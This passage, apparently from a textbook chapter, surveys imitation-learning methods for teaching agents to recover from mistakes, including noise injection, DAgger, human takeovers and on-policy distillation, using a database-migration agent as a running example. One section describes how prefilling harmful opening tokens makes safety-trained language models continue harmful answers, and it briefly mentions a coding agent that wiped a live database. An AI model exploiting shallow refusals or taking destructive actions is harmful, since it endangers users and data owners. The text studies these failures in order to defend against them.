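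One of the paper's examples is a ranger patrol trying to stop poachers. If the rangers always patrol in the same way, they learn only how poachers respond to that patrol. Two accounts of what the poachers want may predict the same response to that patrol but different responses to a new one. The paper proves that in some games, the leader (here, the rangers) cannot learn enough to choose well from any single policy, however long it watches the follower (the poachers). Its algorithm therefore varies the leader's policy, choosing policies that would draw the most informative responses from the follower. The leader's remaining loss shrinks as 1/√K after K observations, so halving the loss takes four times as many observations.

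This guarantee covers one-step games and rewards built from known features. It also assumes that the follower responds only to the current policy, choosing actions with higher rewards more often. A colleague who realized that the company was experimenting might violate this assumption by behaving well until the experiment was over.

To choose a policy for the migration, the company could have the agent stop after damage in some test runs and restore a backup in others, then compare how often tables are damaged. Each restore carries a penalty of 1 and stopping carries a penalty of 3, so the agent should keep restoring if a colleague gives up after one or two attempts, but stop the first time if the colleague would damage the table four or more times.

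## Recovery data from deliberate and recorded mistakes

Developers can specify what an agent should do in a state that correct demonstrations miss by recording someone dealing with that state. *Recovery data* are examples that start from a mistake or disturbance and show how to correct it. In early work on self-driving cars, Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia (2016) found an easy way to make such examples without the driver having to leave the lane. They trained a neural network to steer from camera images and mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the central one. A picture from the left camera looks like the view from a car that has drifted left, so they paired it with a steering command that would bring such a car back to the middle.

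This works because the right correction can be computed from geometry. In most tasks an expert has to demonstrate it, but an expert who makes no mistakes won't demonstrate any corrections. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the expert has to keep recovering. It shapes the noise to resemble the learner's errors, which it measures again after each round of training, so the recordings concentrate on states the learner is likely to reach.

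### Adding noise to the expert's actions

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe a simpler version with fixed noise and a single round of recording:

1. Choose the size of the noise and the share of runs to leave clean.
2. Record the clean runs as usual.
3. In the other runs, let the expert choose an action at each step, add random noise to it and carry out the result.
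4. Store each state with the action that the expert chose, without the noise.
5. Train by behavior cloning on all the runs together.

When noise is deliberately added to demonstrations, it is easy to train on the wrong actions. On a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that copying the noisy actions was catastrophic when the noise was large, while copying the intended actions improved performance.

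For the migration, noise means occasionally replacing the expert's command with a wrong one, on a test copy of the database. If the expert restores a backup each time, the recordings contain the following:

| Noise per step | Runs that reach M | Average number of examples of M in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing damage at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 20 | 594 |
| 5% | 64% | 100 | 117 |

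More noise therefore saves the expert's time, but too much changes what the expert should do. At 20% noise, an expert who took the noise into account would stop after an early slip, and the agent would learn to do the same. The company should ask its experts to respond as if later slips will be as rare as they are for the agent. At 5% noise, this instruction makes no difference, because restoring is still the best response.

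The engineers' choice of noise is a choice of tremble distribution, except that their trembles stay large enough to produce examples, while Selten's shrink to zero. As with Selten's trembles, the relative frequency of different mistakes matters when the agent cannot tell them apart. In the missing table example with ten steps left, restoring the table brings a loss of 1 after an accidental deletion and 10 after a deliberate one, while reporting brings a loss of 3 either way. If the noise produces only accidents, the experts always restore the table, and so does the agent. If half the missing tables in real use were deleted deliberately, the agent then loses 5.5 on average, when it would have lost 3 by reporting.

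Staging deliberate deletions as well as accidental ones is not enough if the experts know which kind they are looking at. They will restore the table after an accidental deletion and continue without it after a deliberate one. An agent that can't tell the two apart will learn to do each half the time, for an average loss of 5.25. For the recordings to teach the agent to report the missing table, the experts must see no more than the agent will see.

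### How noise limits compounding errors

When a system may be unstable, no method that learns only from perfect recordings can guarantee that its error won't grow exponentially. In the two-car example, even a single push off center helps, because the learner can identify which car it is in from the expert's correction.

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. Let the *demonstration error* be the squared difference between the learner's actions and the expert's, added up over a recorded run. Let the *trajectory error* be the squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's run from the same start, capped at 1 for each step. If half the runs are clean and the noise has size σ, then

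trajectory error ≤ C × H × (demonstration error) / σ²,

where C depends on the system but not on the length of the run, H. The error grows in proportion to H instead of exponentially. The result assumes that the expert keeps the system stable, that the system, the expert and the learned policy all respond smoothly to small changes, and that σ stays below a limit that depends on how smooth they are.

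Below that limit, more noise gives a better bound. Simpler analyses suggested keeping the noise tiny, because noisy runs wander from the ideal path and the effects do not average out. A policy trained only on noisy runs can therefore be slightly wrong on the path itself. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can leave an error on the order of σ⁴ however well the policy fits the recordings. The clean runs remove this error by showing the learner what to do on the path.

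Random noise chosen without looking at the learner still produces the right corrections, because a learner's mistakes enter the system through its actions, just as the noise does. Noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest, so the recordings contain the largest corrections where they are most needed. In tests on simulated robots, this single round of recording did about as well as DART and DAgger, which both collect data repeatedly as the learner changes. Once the training set contained enough noisy runs, the exact share of clean ones hardly mattered.

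The theorem does not cover the migration, because a wrong command is not a small perturbation and a database with a broken table does not lie smoothly between two intact ones. The case for adding noise in the migration rests on the simple counting in the table above. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in every direction may not suit robots that do very delicate work.

### Committing to several actions at once

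Some systems settle without any control. For those systems, action chunking can replace the change to the data. In action chunking, the policy carries out several planned actions before it observes the state again.

Suppose a learner in car A has learned car B's steering rule and a model of how car B moves. It starts one centimeter off center. If it checks its position at every step, its error grows by 10% each time and reaches 1.46 centimeters after four steps. If it plans four steps at once, it chooses steering movements of 0.6, −0.06, 0.006 and −0.0006 centimeters, which would bring car B almost exactly to the center. In car A, the error goes to 1.1, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.12 centimeters. The first movement is as wrong as before, but the learner does not react to the result with another large mistake, so the car's own tendency to return to the center reduces the error.

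Zhang and colleagues proved that this holds generally for systems that are stable without control, provided that the action chunks are long enough and the learner's policy is stable in the learner's own model of the system, even if that model is wrong. The trajectory error is then at most a constant times the demonstration error, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. Planning a long chunk but carrying out only its first action gives no such protection. In a simulated task of hanging a tool on a stand, success rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks.

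Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a built-in controller moves the hand to the position the policy outputs. Without such stability, chunking can do serious damage, as it did on the simulated running robot. It would also harm the migration, because a broken table doesn't repair itself and an agent that sent five commands before checking the result would discover the damage later.

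### Recoveries on real robots

Ordinary robot recordings contain few recoveries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, checked a sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found one in only 3.7% of the runs. Their own method starts with ordinary demonstrations and trains a policy on them. The robot then attempts the task while a person watches, ready to take control when failure looks imminent. Two rules govern what the person does:

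- Move the robot back to a position like those in the earlier demonstrations, and only then complete the current part of the task.
- End the run as soon as that part is complete.

Going back is usually easier to learn than finishing from an awkward position, even though it undoes progress. A shirt can lie almost anywhere on a table before the robot picks it up, whereas it has to sit on the hanger in one particular way. Once the robot can undo a failed attempt, it can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, at least one of four will succeed 94% of the time. The rule about ending the run saves effort, because anything recorded later would start from a situation that the person had helped to create and that the robot might never reach alone.

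Hu and colleagues tested the method with two robot arms on hanging a shirt, sealing the lid of an airtight container, packing a burger into a takeout box and a simulated assembly task. With five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An uncut recording on the *RaC* project page shows 48 successes in 60 trials, or 80%. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, or 89 hours if each took a minute, as Hu and colleagues assumed. Another, GR-3, used 116 hours and reached about 64%, which they estimated by measuring a diagram. The robots also differed, so these comparisons are rough. On their own robot, the method was at least twice as data-efficient for shirt hanging as collecting additional ordinary demonstrations.

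They also found that policies from later rounds recovered and succeeded more often. But those policies had trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation does not show how much of the improvement came from the recoveries. A comparison in the simulated task gives better evidence about the rules. When people took over without having to go back first, they recorded three to ten times as much forward correction as recovery, and the share of recovery shrank as training went on.

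Even five hours is expensive if every recording requires a robot. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EgoRecovery*, had people stage failures and fix them with their own hands, while cameras recorded the scene from their point of view. A person could record about 517 recoveries per hour this way, compared with 49 when operating a robot remotely. The tasks were inserting a cup brush, sweeping a table, placing a round disk and stacking cubes. These are the average success rates over all four, for policies that also trained on 50 ordinary robot demonstrations per task:

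| Additional training data per task | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human demonstrations without failures | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same recoveries, with the EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

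The first two rows are clear evidence that more correct demonstrations do not teach recovery. With 300 of them, the robot got better at the task but did not recover in any of 80 trials.

Human recoveries alone helped little because a hand moves differently from a gripper. The EgoRecovery method therefore uses them only to learn the size and timing of the remaining correction, and learns direction and grip from the robot recordings. It also trains a *gate*, a part of the network that estimates from the robot's current observations whether recovery is necessary. The correction signal affects the robot's movements only when the gate is open. With the signal always on, success from a normal start fell from 80% to 70%, because the robot tried to recover when it didn't need to. Success from a failure also fell, from 85% to 70%.

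The advantage over simple mixing is 68 successes instead of 57 in 80 trials, so chance may explain some of it. The saving in labor is easier to establish, because operators who spent the same time entirely on robot recoveries would have collected about 80 per task, and a policy trained on that many recovered in 60% of trials.

### Mistakes already in the records

Many companies already have recordings of imperfect work, such as the logs of less experienced database administrators. These logs contain both mistakes and repairs, usually unlabeled. Earlier methods selected actions that resembled the expert's. They would discard repairs such as restoring a broken table, because an expert who never broke a table would not have demonstrated how to restore one.

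Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, judge an action by the state it leads to. They train a classifier to recognize states like those in the expert's recordings, then search imperfect runs for such states and collect the actions that led to them. They train the policy on these actions together with the expert's, using weights that limit interference between the two. They report that the method beat existing ones on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five.

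They also proved a bound for a simplified case, in which the environment has no randomness and the extra data show how to get from unfamiliar starting states to familiar ones in one step. The average gap to the expert is then at most

H × ε_o + (δ + 1) × √(ε_e × (1 − ε_s)).

Here ε_e is the probability that the starting state is missing from the expert's recordings, ε_s is the probability that it is missing from the extra ones, and ε_o is the probability that it is missing from both. δ is the largest difference in the expert's total reward between any two starting states. Only the term for states missing from both sets grows with the length of the run, so a bad start loses only a limited amount of reward when the extra recordings contain a way back.

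In the migration logs, restoring a backup leads to an intact database at the next step, so the method would select it. Pressing on leads to another broken state, so the method would leave it out. This is right only because the losses happen to favor restoring. Stopping to report never leads back to a state in the expert's recordings, so the method would reject it even if restoring caused far greater losses. The method would also select restoring a table that its owner had deleted on purpose. Yue and colleagues explicitly assume that, without other knowledge, going back to a familiar state is better than acting at random. This does not make going back better than asking someone. The first rule of RaC also favors familiar states, although there a person can decide when to make an exception.

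### Answers that begin badly

A language model's context includes what it has written so far, so a bad opening can put it in a state that its training data leave out. *Safety training* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that this training mainly affected the first few *tokens* (words or parts of words) of an answer. They compared the predictions of Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly at the start and much less later on.

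The safety-trained models had learned to open with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In most cases this prevented a harmful answer, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Even the version without safety training gave few harmful answers once its answer began with a full refusal phrase. But when an answer had already begun harmfully, the safety-trained model often continued it, in 42.1% of tests after five harmful tokens and in 57.0% after 40.

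The mathematics is the same as for the damaged database. Let h₁ be the first token of a harmful answer. The probability of the whole answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(h₁) × P(rest of the answer | h₁).

Training can make this product arbitrarily small by shrinking P(h₁), and the second factor then has almost no influence on the loss. Ordinary training data do not constrain the second factor either. People who write example answers don't begin to help with a harmful request and then change their minds. A model that learns from ratings of its own answers soon opens nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, which leaves few bad openings to rate.

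Qi and colleagues added the missing states to the training data. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal came at once. In the other half it followed the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random between 1 and 100. The loss was

−log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer),

which rewards the model for turning back but not for producing the opening. The training set also contained harmless requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its other abilities. Afterwards, the model carried on harmfully in 2.8% of tests after five tokens and in 4.5% after 40. Its general usefulness fell slightly, from winning 51.8% of comparisons with a reference model to winning 49.5%.

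Those tests used openings no longer than the ones in the training data. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer openings and found that the protection weakened steadily as length increased. With openings of 500 tokens, models trained to turn back did so about 40% of the time. Training still helped. Gemma-2-9B turned back in 47% to 61% of cases with training, depending on the set of requests, and in at most 1.3% without it. The test counted only standard refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it missed any model that turned back later or with different wording. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

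One explanation is that a 500-token opening is again a state missing from the training data. Another, from Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, is that training sends a weaker signal to later positions in an answer, so safety training remains incomplete there. Their remedy puts extra pressure on tokens that the model favored more strongly before safety training. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced harmful continuations to 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for Qi and colleagues' method and 23.0% for the original model. The difference between the two methods is too small to decide between the explanations. A better test would train models on openings of different lengths and check whether each model's protection fails soon after the longest opening it was trained on.

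The models seem to represent more about a bad answer than their behavior suggests. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the marker that opens a model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, and many models then refused to go on. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity at that marker recognized nearly all the harmful answers, even after 2,500 tokens. Like the gate in EgoRecovery, the classifier separates detecting that something has gone wrong from deciding what to do next.

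### Copied mistakes and missing ones

Any recording of a repair includes the mistake or its result, so careless training can teach the mistake along with the repair. Suppose the company records migrations with 5% noise and stores the commands the database received instead of the ones the experts intended. Behavior cloning would then teach the agent to issue a wrong command in 5% of steps. Even if the agent restored a backup after each wrong command, its average loss would be 1.00 per run, five times as high as before.

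The methods above avoid this by choosing what the policy imitates. Noise injection stores the intended action, Hu and colleagues omit the robot's own steps from any run in which a person had to intervene, and Qi and colleagues calculate the loss only on the refusal. Choosing what to imitate is easy when someone staged the mistake or took over at a known moment. It is harder with old logs because they rarely mark where a mistake began, and a command that looks wrong may have been a sensible response to something the log doesn't show.

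It is harder to know whether the recordings contain the right mistakes. Hu and colleagues doubt that people can stage them in advance, because a policy's errors depend on the policy. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that staging can work well, but they tested the robot only on failures from the same family as the staged ones, and they do not claim that it would handle a new kind. The coding agent that wiped a live database in July 2026 had given a valid address to a tool that expected a different one. Replacing the agent's commands at random would seldom produce that mistake. Noise in its commands would never produce a full disk or a hostile colleague, so engineers would have to stage those separately.

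A small gap in the recordings can account for much of the remaining loss. Suppose the recordings cover nine-tenths of the damage that the migration agent causes, and the agent restores a backup in those cases but continues without restoring in the rest. It then loses about 0.39 per run on average, nearly twice the 0.20 it would lose by always restoring. More than half of that 0.39 comes from the tenth that the recordings don't cover.

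## DAgger and expert labels for states the learner reaches

In DAgger, short for *dataset aggregation*, the learner acts and makes its own mistakes, and an expert says what to do in each state that results. Nobody has to guess which mistakes the learner will make, as people do when they stage mistakes for it. Ross and colleagues proposed the algorithm in 2011, and several current methods for training language-model agents build on it.

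### The algorithm

1. Record expert demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behavior cloning.
2. Run the current policy and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert to label each of these states with the action the expert would take there.
4. Add the labeled states to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, then return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation runs.

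Suppose the company runs its cloned migration agent 100 times on a test copy of the database, and the agent continues the migration after a table is damaged. About 18 runs reach M. A broken table stays broken, so those 18 runs contain about 197 steps with a damaged table. A database administrator labels each of these steps "restore a backup", unless it is the last step of the run. If the retrained agent follows the labels, it still slips once in a hundred steps, but its average loss falls from 1.97 to 0.20 per run.

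DAgger collects more of these labels when the agent handles breaks badly. If the agent keeps working after a break, 100 runs leave fewer than one of the 20 damaged states unlabeled on average. If it already restored a backup every time, each break would last only one step, and about seven of the 20 states would be unlabeled.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. The policy trained by behavior cloning kept falling off no matter how many laps the expert recorded, because the laps were nearly identical. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, so the training data came to include the expert's actions for getting free.

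Early policies can also fill the data with useless repetition, such as hundreds of pictures of Mario facing the same wall. DAgger therefore lets the expert choose some actions at first, with a probability that shrinks toward zero. This slightly improved the final result in the Mario game.

### Why the loss stops growing with the square of the run

Let πᵢ be the policy in round i, and let ℓᵢ(π) be the error rate of a policy π on the states that πᵢ reaches. Then ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is a policy's error rate on its own states. A training method has *no regret* if, over N rounds,

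(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N,

where γ_N goes to zero as N grows. In words, the policies do almost as well on average as the best single policy that one could pick afterwards with all the data in hand. (This regret is unrelated to the gain from disobeying a mediator.) The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Call the best single policy's average error ε_N. The average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is then at most ε_N + γ_N.
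2. At least one policy in the sequence is no worse than the average, so its error rate on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.
3. By the recoverability bound, uHε′, this policy loses at most uH(ε_N + γ_N) more than the expert.

Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere like a bowl. γ_N then shrinks almost as fast as 1/N, so its contribution falls to a constant after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH.

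If u is 1, H is 20, and ε_N and ε are both 0.01, the main term is 0.20, while the bound H²ε is 4. The smaller bound applies because DAgger also measures errors in the states that follow a mistake.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem is only a rough guide to their behavior. ε_N can also be much larger than the error on the demonstrations. For example, a network too small to distinguish a broken table from an intact one will keep making errors on one or the other, however many expert labels it gets.

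### States that nobody labels

DAgger collects labels only in states that some version of the learner has reached. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 migrations, five rounds of 100 runs have a 61% chance of missing it. The guarantee allows this because a fault that rare adds at most 0.02 to the average loss, even if the agent loses all 20 steps whenever it occurs.

That reasoning fails if the fault becomes more common once the agent is deployed, as it would if a hostile colleague could cause it at will. BLADES, the extension of DAgger to strategic agents, deals with this by sending a deviating agent into such states during training. Extra rounds cannot supply a label for a full disk if the test server's disk never fills. The labels also go out of date. If the company later gives the agent a faster copying tool that fails in new ways, the agent will reach states that none of its earlier versions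 reached.

### Labels with losses attached, and people who take over

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is easy to copy. A learner that counts only disagreements might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

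Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, records losses instead. The learner runs until a random step and tries one action, then the expert finishes the run. The total loss from that step on becomes the label. If the migration agent finds a broken table at step 5, restoring a backup gets the label 1. Continuing the migration gets 2, because the table stays broken for one step before the expert restores it. Stopping gets 3. An agent that can't always match the expert learns from these numbers which mistakes to avoid most.

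The recovery method RaC is a *human-gated* version of DAgger, in which a person decides when to take control from the learner. Taking over is often easier than labeling actions while the learner stays in control, because people find it hard to judge how to steer a car that doesn't respond to their steering. But the person's judgment determines which states get labels. A database administrator who steps in only when a table disappears will never label the smaller errors that led to it.

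### Switching models in the middle of a run

For a language-model agent, the expert is usually a stronger model, which can supply thousands of labels. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that fix bugs in software projects. A run can last up to 80 *turns*, each consisting of some reasoning, a command and the command's output. The paper found that the histories of student and expert models grew further apart over most of a run, even when the student had trained on that expert's runs.

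They give two reasons why DAgger's labels suit these agents badly. First, developers usually keep only runs whose final code passes the project's tests, and a single suggested action can't be checked this way. Second, relabeling makes training less efficient. In an ordinary run, each turn's context contains the turns before it, so a model can learn from the whole run in one pass. After relabeling, the context at turn 6 contains the learner's action from turn 5 instead of the expert's, so one pass is no longer enough.

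*On-policy expert corrections* avoid both problems:

1. The student model starts the task.
2. At a random turn, up to the 30th, the expert model takes over with the full history. Nothing tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. The expert finishes the task.
4. The developers keep the run if the code passes the tests and the run has no long repetitive loops.
5. The student trains only on the expert's turns.

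In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

The main tests used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. These are the results for a student with 32 billion parameters and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert:

| Additional training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
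| 2,000 full expert runs and 961 corrections | 40.0% |
| The same mixture, also copying the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same mixture, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The student solved 20 more problems when corrections replaced about a third of the expert runs, though chance could explain part of the difference. The choice of which turns to copy had a larger effect. Training on the student's own turns removed almost all of the gain, even though every run had ended in a working fix. Repetitive runs made up less than 4% of the corrections, and they had also passed the tests.

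DAgger's guarantee does not extend to corrections. After the switch to the expert, the rest of the run covers only states the expert reaches, so it shows how the expert completes a repair but not what to do if the student's own attempt fails. Lauffer and colleagues suggest repeating the process as the student changes, which would at least keep the part of each run before the switch up to date.

### A label for every turn

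Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, returned to labeling every turn. A random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted on each turn, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher labeled the turn either way. To reduce training computation, they packed labels with a shared history into one training sequence. They also tried a version modeled on AggreVaTe, in which the student started each episode and the teacher finished it.

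The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They trained on problems from SWE-Gym, another collection of software tasks, and took a test of 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified:

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
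| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Reinforcement learning had only 293 training problems, so its low scores can't be compared fairly with those of the other methods. Mixing by turn solved 17 or 18 more problems than distillation, depending on the student. Either difference alone could be partly luck, but the methods ranked in the same order for both students.

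The mixture helped most early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student trained on mixed runs solved 20 of 100 test problems, compared with 13 for the one trained by on-policy distillation. A weak student working alone soon gets stuck, so most of the teacher's labels go to hopeless runs. With more training, the cloned student's choices drifted from the teacher's again in states the student reached, while those of students trained on mixed runs did not.

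Both studies report how many problems the agents solved, which depends on both how often they made mistakes and how often they recovered from them. Starting each agent from the same histories containing mistakes would test recovery directly.

### On-policy distillation

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and the teacher grades every token of it. The teacher doesn't write anything. It only calculates how probable each of the student's tokens would have been if the teacher had been writing. In the version that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes, the penalty for a token xₜ after the text x₍<ₜ₎ is

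log π_student(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) − log π_teacher(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎).

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty for that token is log 10, or about 2.3. The average penalty over text the student generates is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero only when the two models agree. The idea comes partly from DAgger, but this teacher only scores the action the student took, while a DAgger expert provides the correct one.

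On-policy distillation takes little computation because the teacher can grade a whole answer at once. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers for a model that initially scored 55.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In Thinking Machines' own experiment, distillation raised a similar model's score from 60% to 70% with an estimated 9 to 30 times less computation than further cloning would have needed.

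By July 2026, *Pass the Baton* (2026) had described the technique as standard in the later stages of training. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the developers that use several specialist teachers at once. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model trained this way, describes seven specialist teachers, each of which grades the student's answers in its own field. *MOPD* (2026) applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters.

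### Teachers that are unreliable after a mistake

DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do in every state the learner reaches. But a teacher model's context includes the student's mistakes, so the teacher may be in an unfamiliar state too. Thinking Machines give an example in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher penalized the phrases that led to the error but not the wrong final answer, because by then the answer was predictable from the preceding text. Similarly, if a migration agent has ignored a broken table for five steps, a teacher with those steps in its context may assign high probability to ignoring the table for a sixth.

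In *O²PD* (2026), a small student and its teacher, each working alone, scored 73.8% and 85.8% on a set of mathematics problems. The teacher's accuracy fell when it had to continue from the student's partial answers, and it fell further the more the student had already written. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher's performance declined markedly when the student was going wrong, and these are the answers that most need correction. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), the teacher's probabilities after a failed start are split between continuing the error and backtracking. If the student is caught in a repetitive loop, the teacher also tends to give the next repetition a high probability, so the student is no longer penalized for it.

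Such grading can make a student worse. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained an already capable student only on problems it was failing. The student came to agree more with its teacher during training, but its accuracy on new problems fell. Grading the tokens that followed from an error could not undo the error, and may have reinforced it.

One remedy is to grade only the beginning of each answer, or to stop early when the answer turns out wrong. This saves computation and avoids the least reliable grades, but it also skips the states that follow a mistake, so the student's behavior there is again unspecified. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) proposes a method of this kind and warns that it may undertrain self-correction and late refusals. The paper recommends lengthening the graded part so that it covers the whole answer by the end of training.

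Another remedy is to keep the student close to states that the teacher knows. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, let the teacher take some of the turns, as in the DAgger experiment on software problems. The tasks were household chores, science experiments and online shopping, all described in text. At first the teacher took every turn, and its share fell to zero over the first 80% of training. Success rates for a student with 1.7 billion parameters show why it had to withdraw:

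| Teacher's share of turns | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| 25% throughout | 16.1% |
| 50% throughout | 15.6% |
| 75% throughout | 14.8% |
| Falling from 100% to zero | 19.9% |

With a larger permanent share, the student earned more partial credit but finished fewer tasks. Li, Zheng and colleagues think the student learned to imitate intermediate steps without learning to recover on its own. They also tested AdaSwitch, which hands the rest of a run to the teacher as soon as the two models disagree strongly. AdaSwitch did worse than plain distillation for two of the three students, perhaps because the student never practiced finishing a run that had gone wrong. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) goes further and starts the student from stored teacher histories, which makes the labels more reliable but limits the student to what those histories cover.

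Before grading a student, the teacher can also learn to recover from states the student reaches. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) collects unfinished student answers of random length and trains the teacher to continue them, rewarding it when the final answer is correct. On mathematics tests, students of these teachers did better on average than students of teachers that had practiced the same kind of problem without a partial answer to continue.

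A more capable teacher does not always produce better training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has something new to offer. When *MOPD* switched to a stronger mathematics teacher whose style differed from the student's, training became unstable, and in one version it collapsed.

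If a reliable test exists, developers can check the teacher's corrections before training on them. *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a student model to write programs that exercise a chip design in simulation. The student wrote several drafts, the teacher revised the worst one, and the revision became training data only if it exercised enough additional parts of the design in simulation. The student eventually passed 69.2% of the test tasks, 5.3 percentage points more than its teacher. This method depends on the test measuring the right thing. For example, a check that all database tables are present would approve restoring a table that its owner had deleted on purpose.

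### Real damage, wasted labels and impossible advice

DAgger requires the learner to make mistakes so that the expert can label the states that follow. The game put the racing kart back on the track after each fall, but a real car has no such reset, and running an untrained migration agent on live customer records would cause the damage the company wants to prevent. Test copies and human takeovers reduce the danger, but they also change which states the learner reaches. For example, a test copy has no colleagues who delete tables.

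Labeling takes experts a lot of time, and most labels teach the agent little. One hundred migrations contain 2,000 steps, of which only about 20 involve a broken table if the agent already restores backups. At half a minute per label, an administrator would need almost 17 hours to label every step, but only ten minutes to label those 20. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that DAgger's advantage depends on whether the expert's effort is counted in runs or in states. No method can improve on behavior cloning in general when effort is counted in runs, but when it is counted in states, a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round provably needs less labeling than behavior cloning, as long as mistakes are easy to recover from.

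A human expert can be as unprepared for a mistake as a teacher model. An administrator who has never broken a table might label M "press on". DAgger would train the agent to do the same, and the agent would lose 1.97 per run on average. This is consistent with the guarantee, because u is 20 when the expert never repairs damage.

Expert labels can also favor actions that the learner can't follow through on. Ross and Bagnell imagine an expert driver who takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs instead of a longer, safe one. A learner that can't drive well enough for the narrow road should take the longer one. AggreVaTe teaches it to take the narrow road anyway, because the losses in its labels assume that the expert will do the rest of the driving.

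The migration agent has the same problem if it lacks permission to restore backups. At step 5, it can continue or stop. AggreVaTe's label for continuing is 2, since the expert would restore the table at the next step, and its label for stopping is 3. The agent therefore continues. At the next step, continuing again has the lower label, and the agent ends up losing 16. An older algorithm, SEARN, calculates the labels by letting the learner finish the run. If the current agent would continue at each later step, the label for continuing is 16, so the retrained agent stops. Ross and Bagnell note that collecting such labels can be impractical, because the learner has to carry out its own bad decisions until the run ends.

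## Inferring the demonstrator's goal and planning from it

Expert labels help only in the states that somebody labels. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to cover every state by inferring the expert's goal. The learner looks for a *reward function* under which the demonstrated runs score as highly as possible. This function gives points for each action in each state. The learner then plans for the highest score from whatever state it reaches, including states that no demonstration visits.

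A goal can be much simpler than the behavior it produces. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) gives the example of a maze, where a reward function only has to mark the exit, but choosing the right move everywhere requires knowing how far every point is from the exit.

### Three goals that fit the same migrations

The recorded migrations fit at least three goals:

- **Finish the steps:** 1 point for each completed step, minus half a point for each command outside the migration plan.
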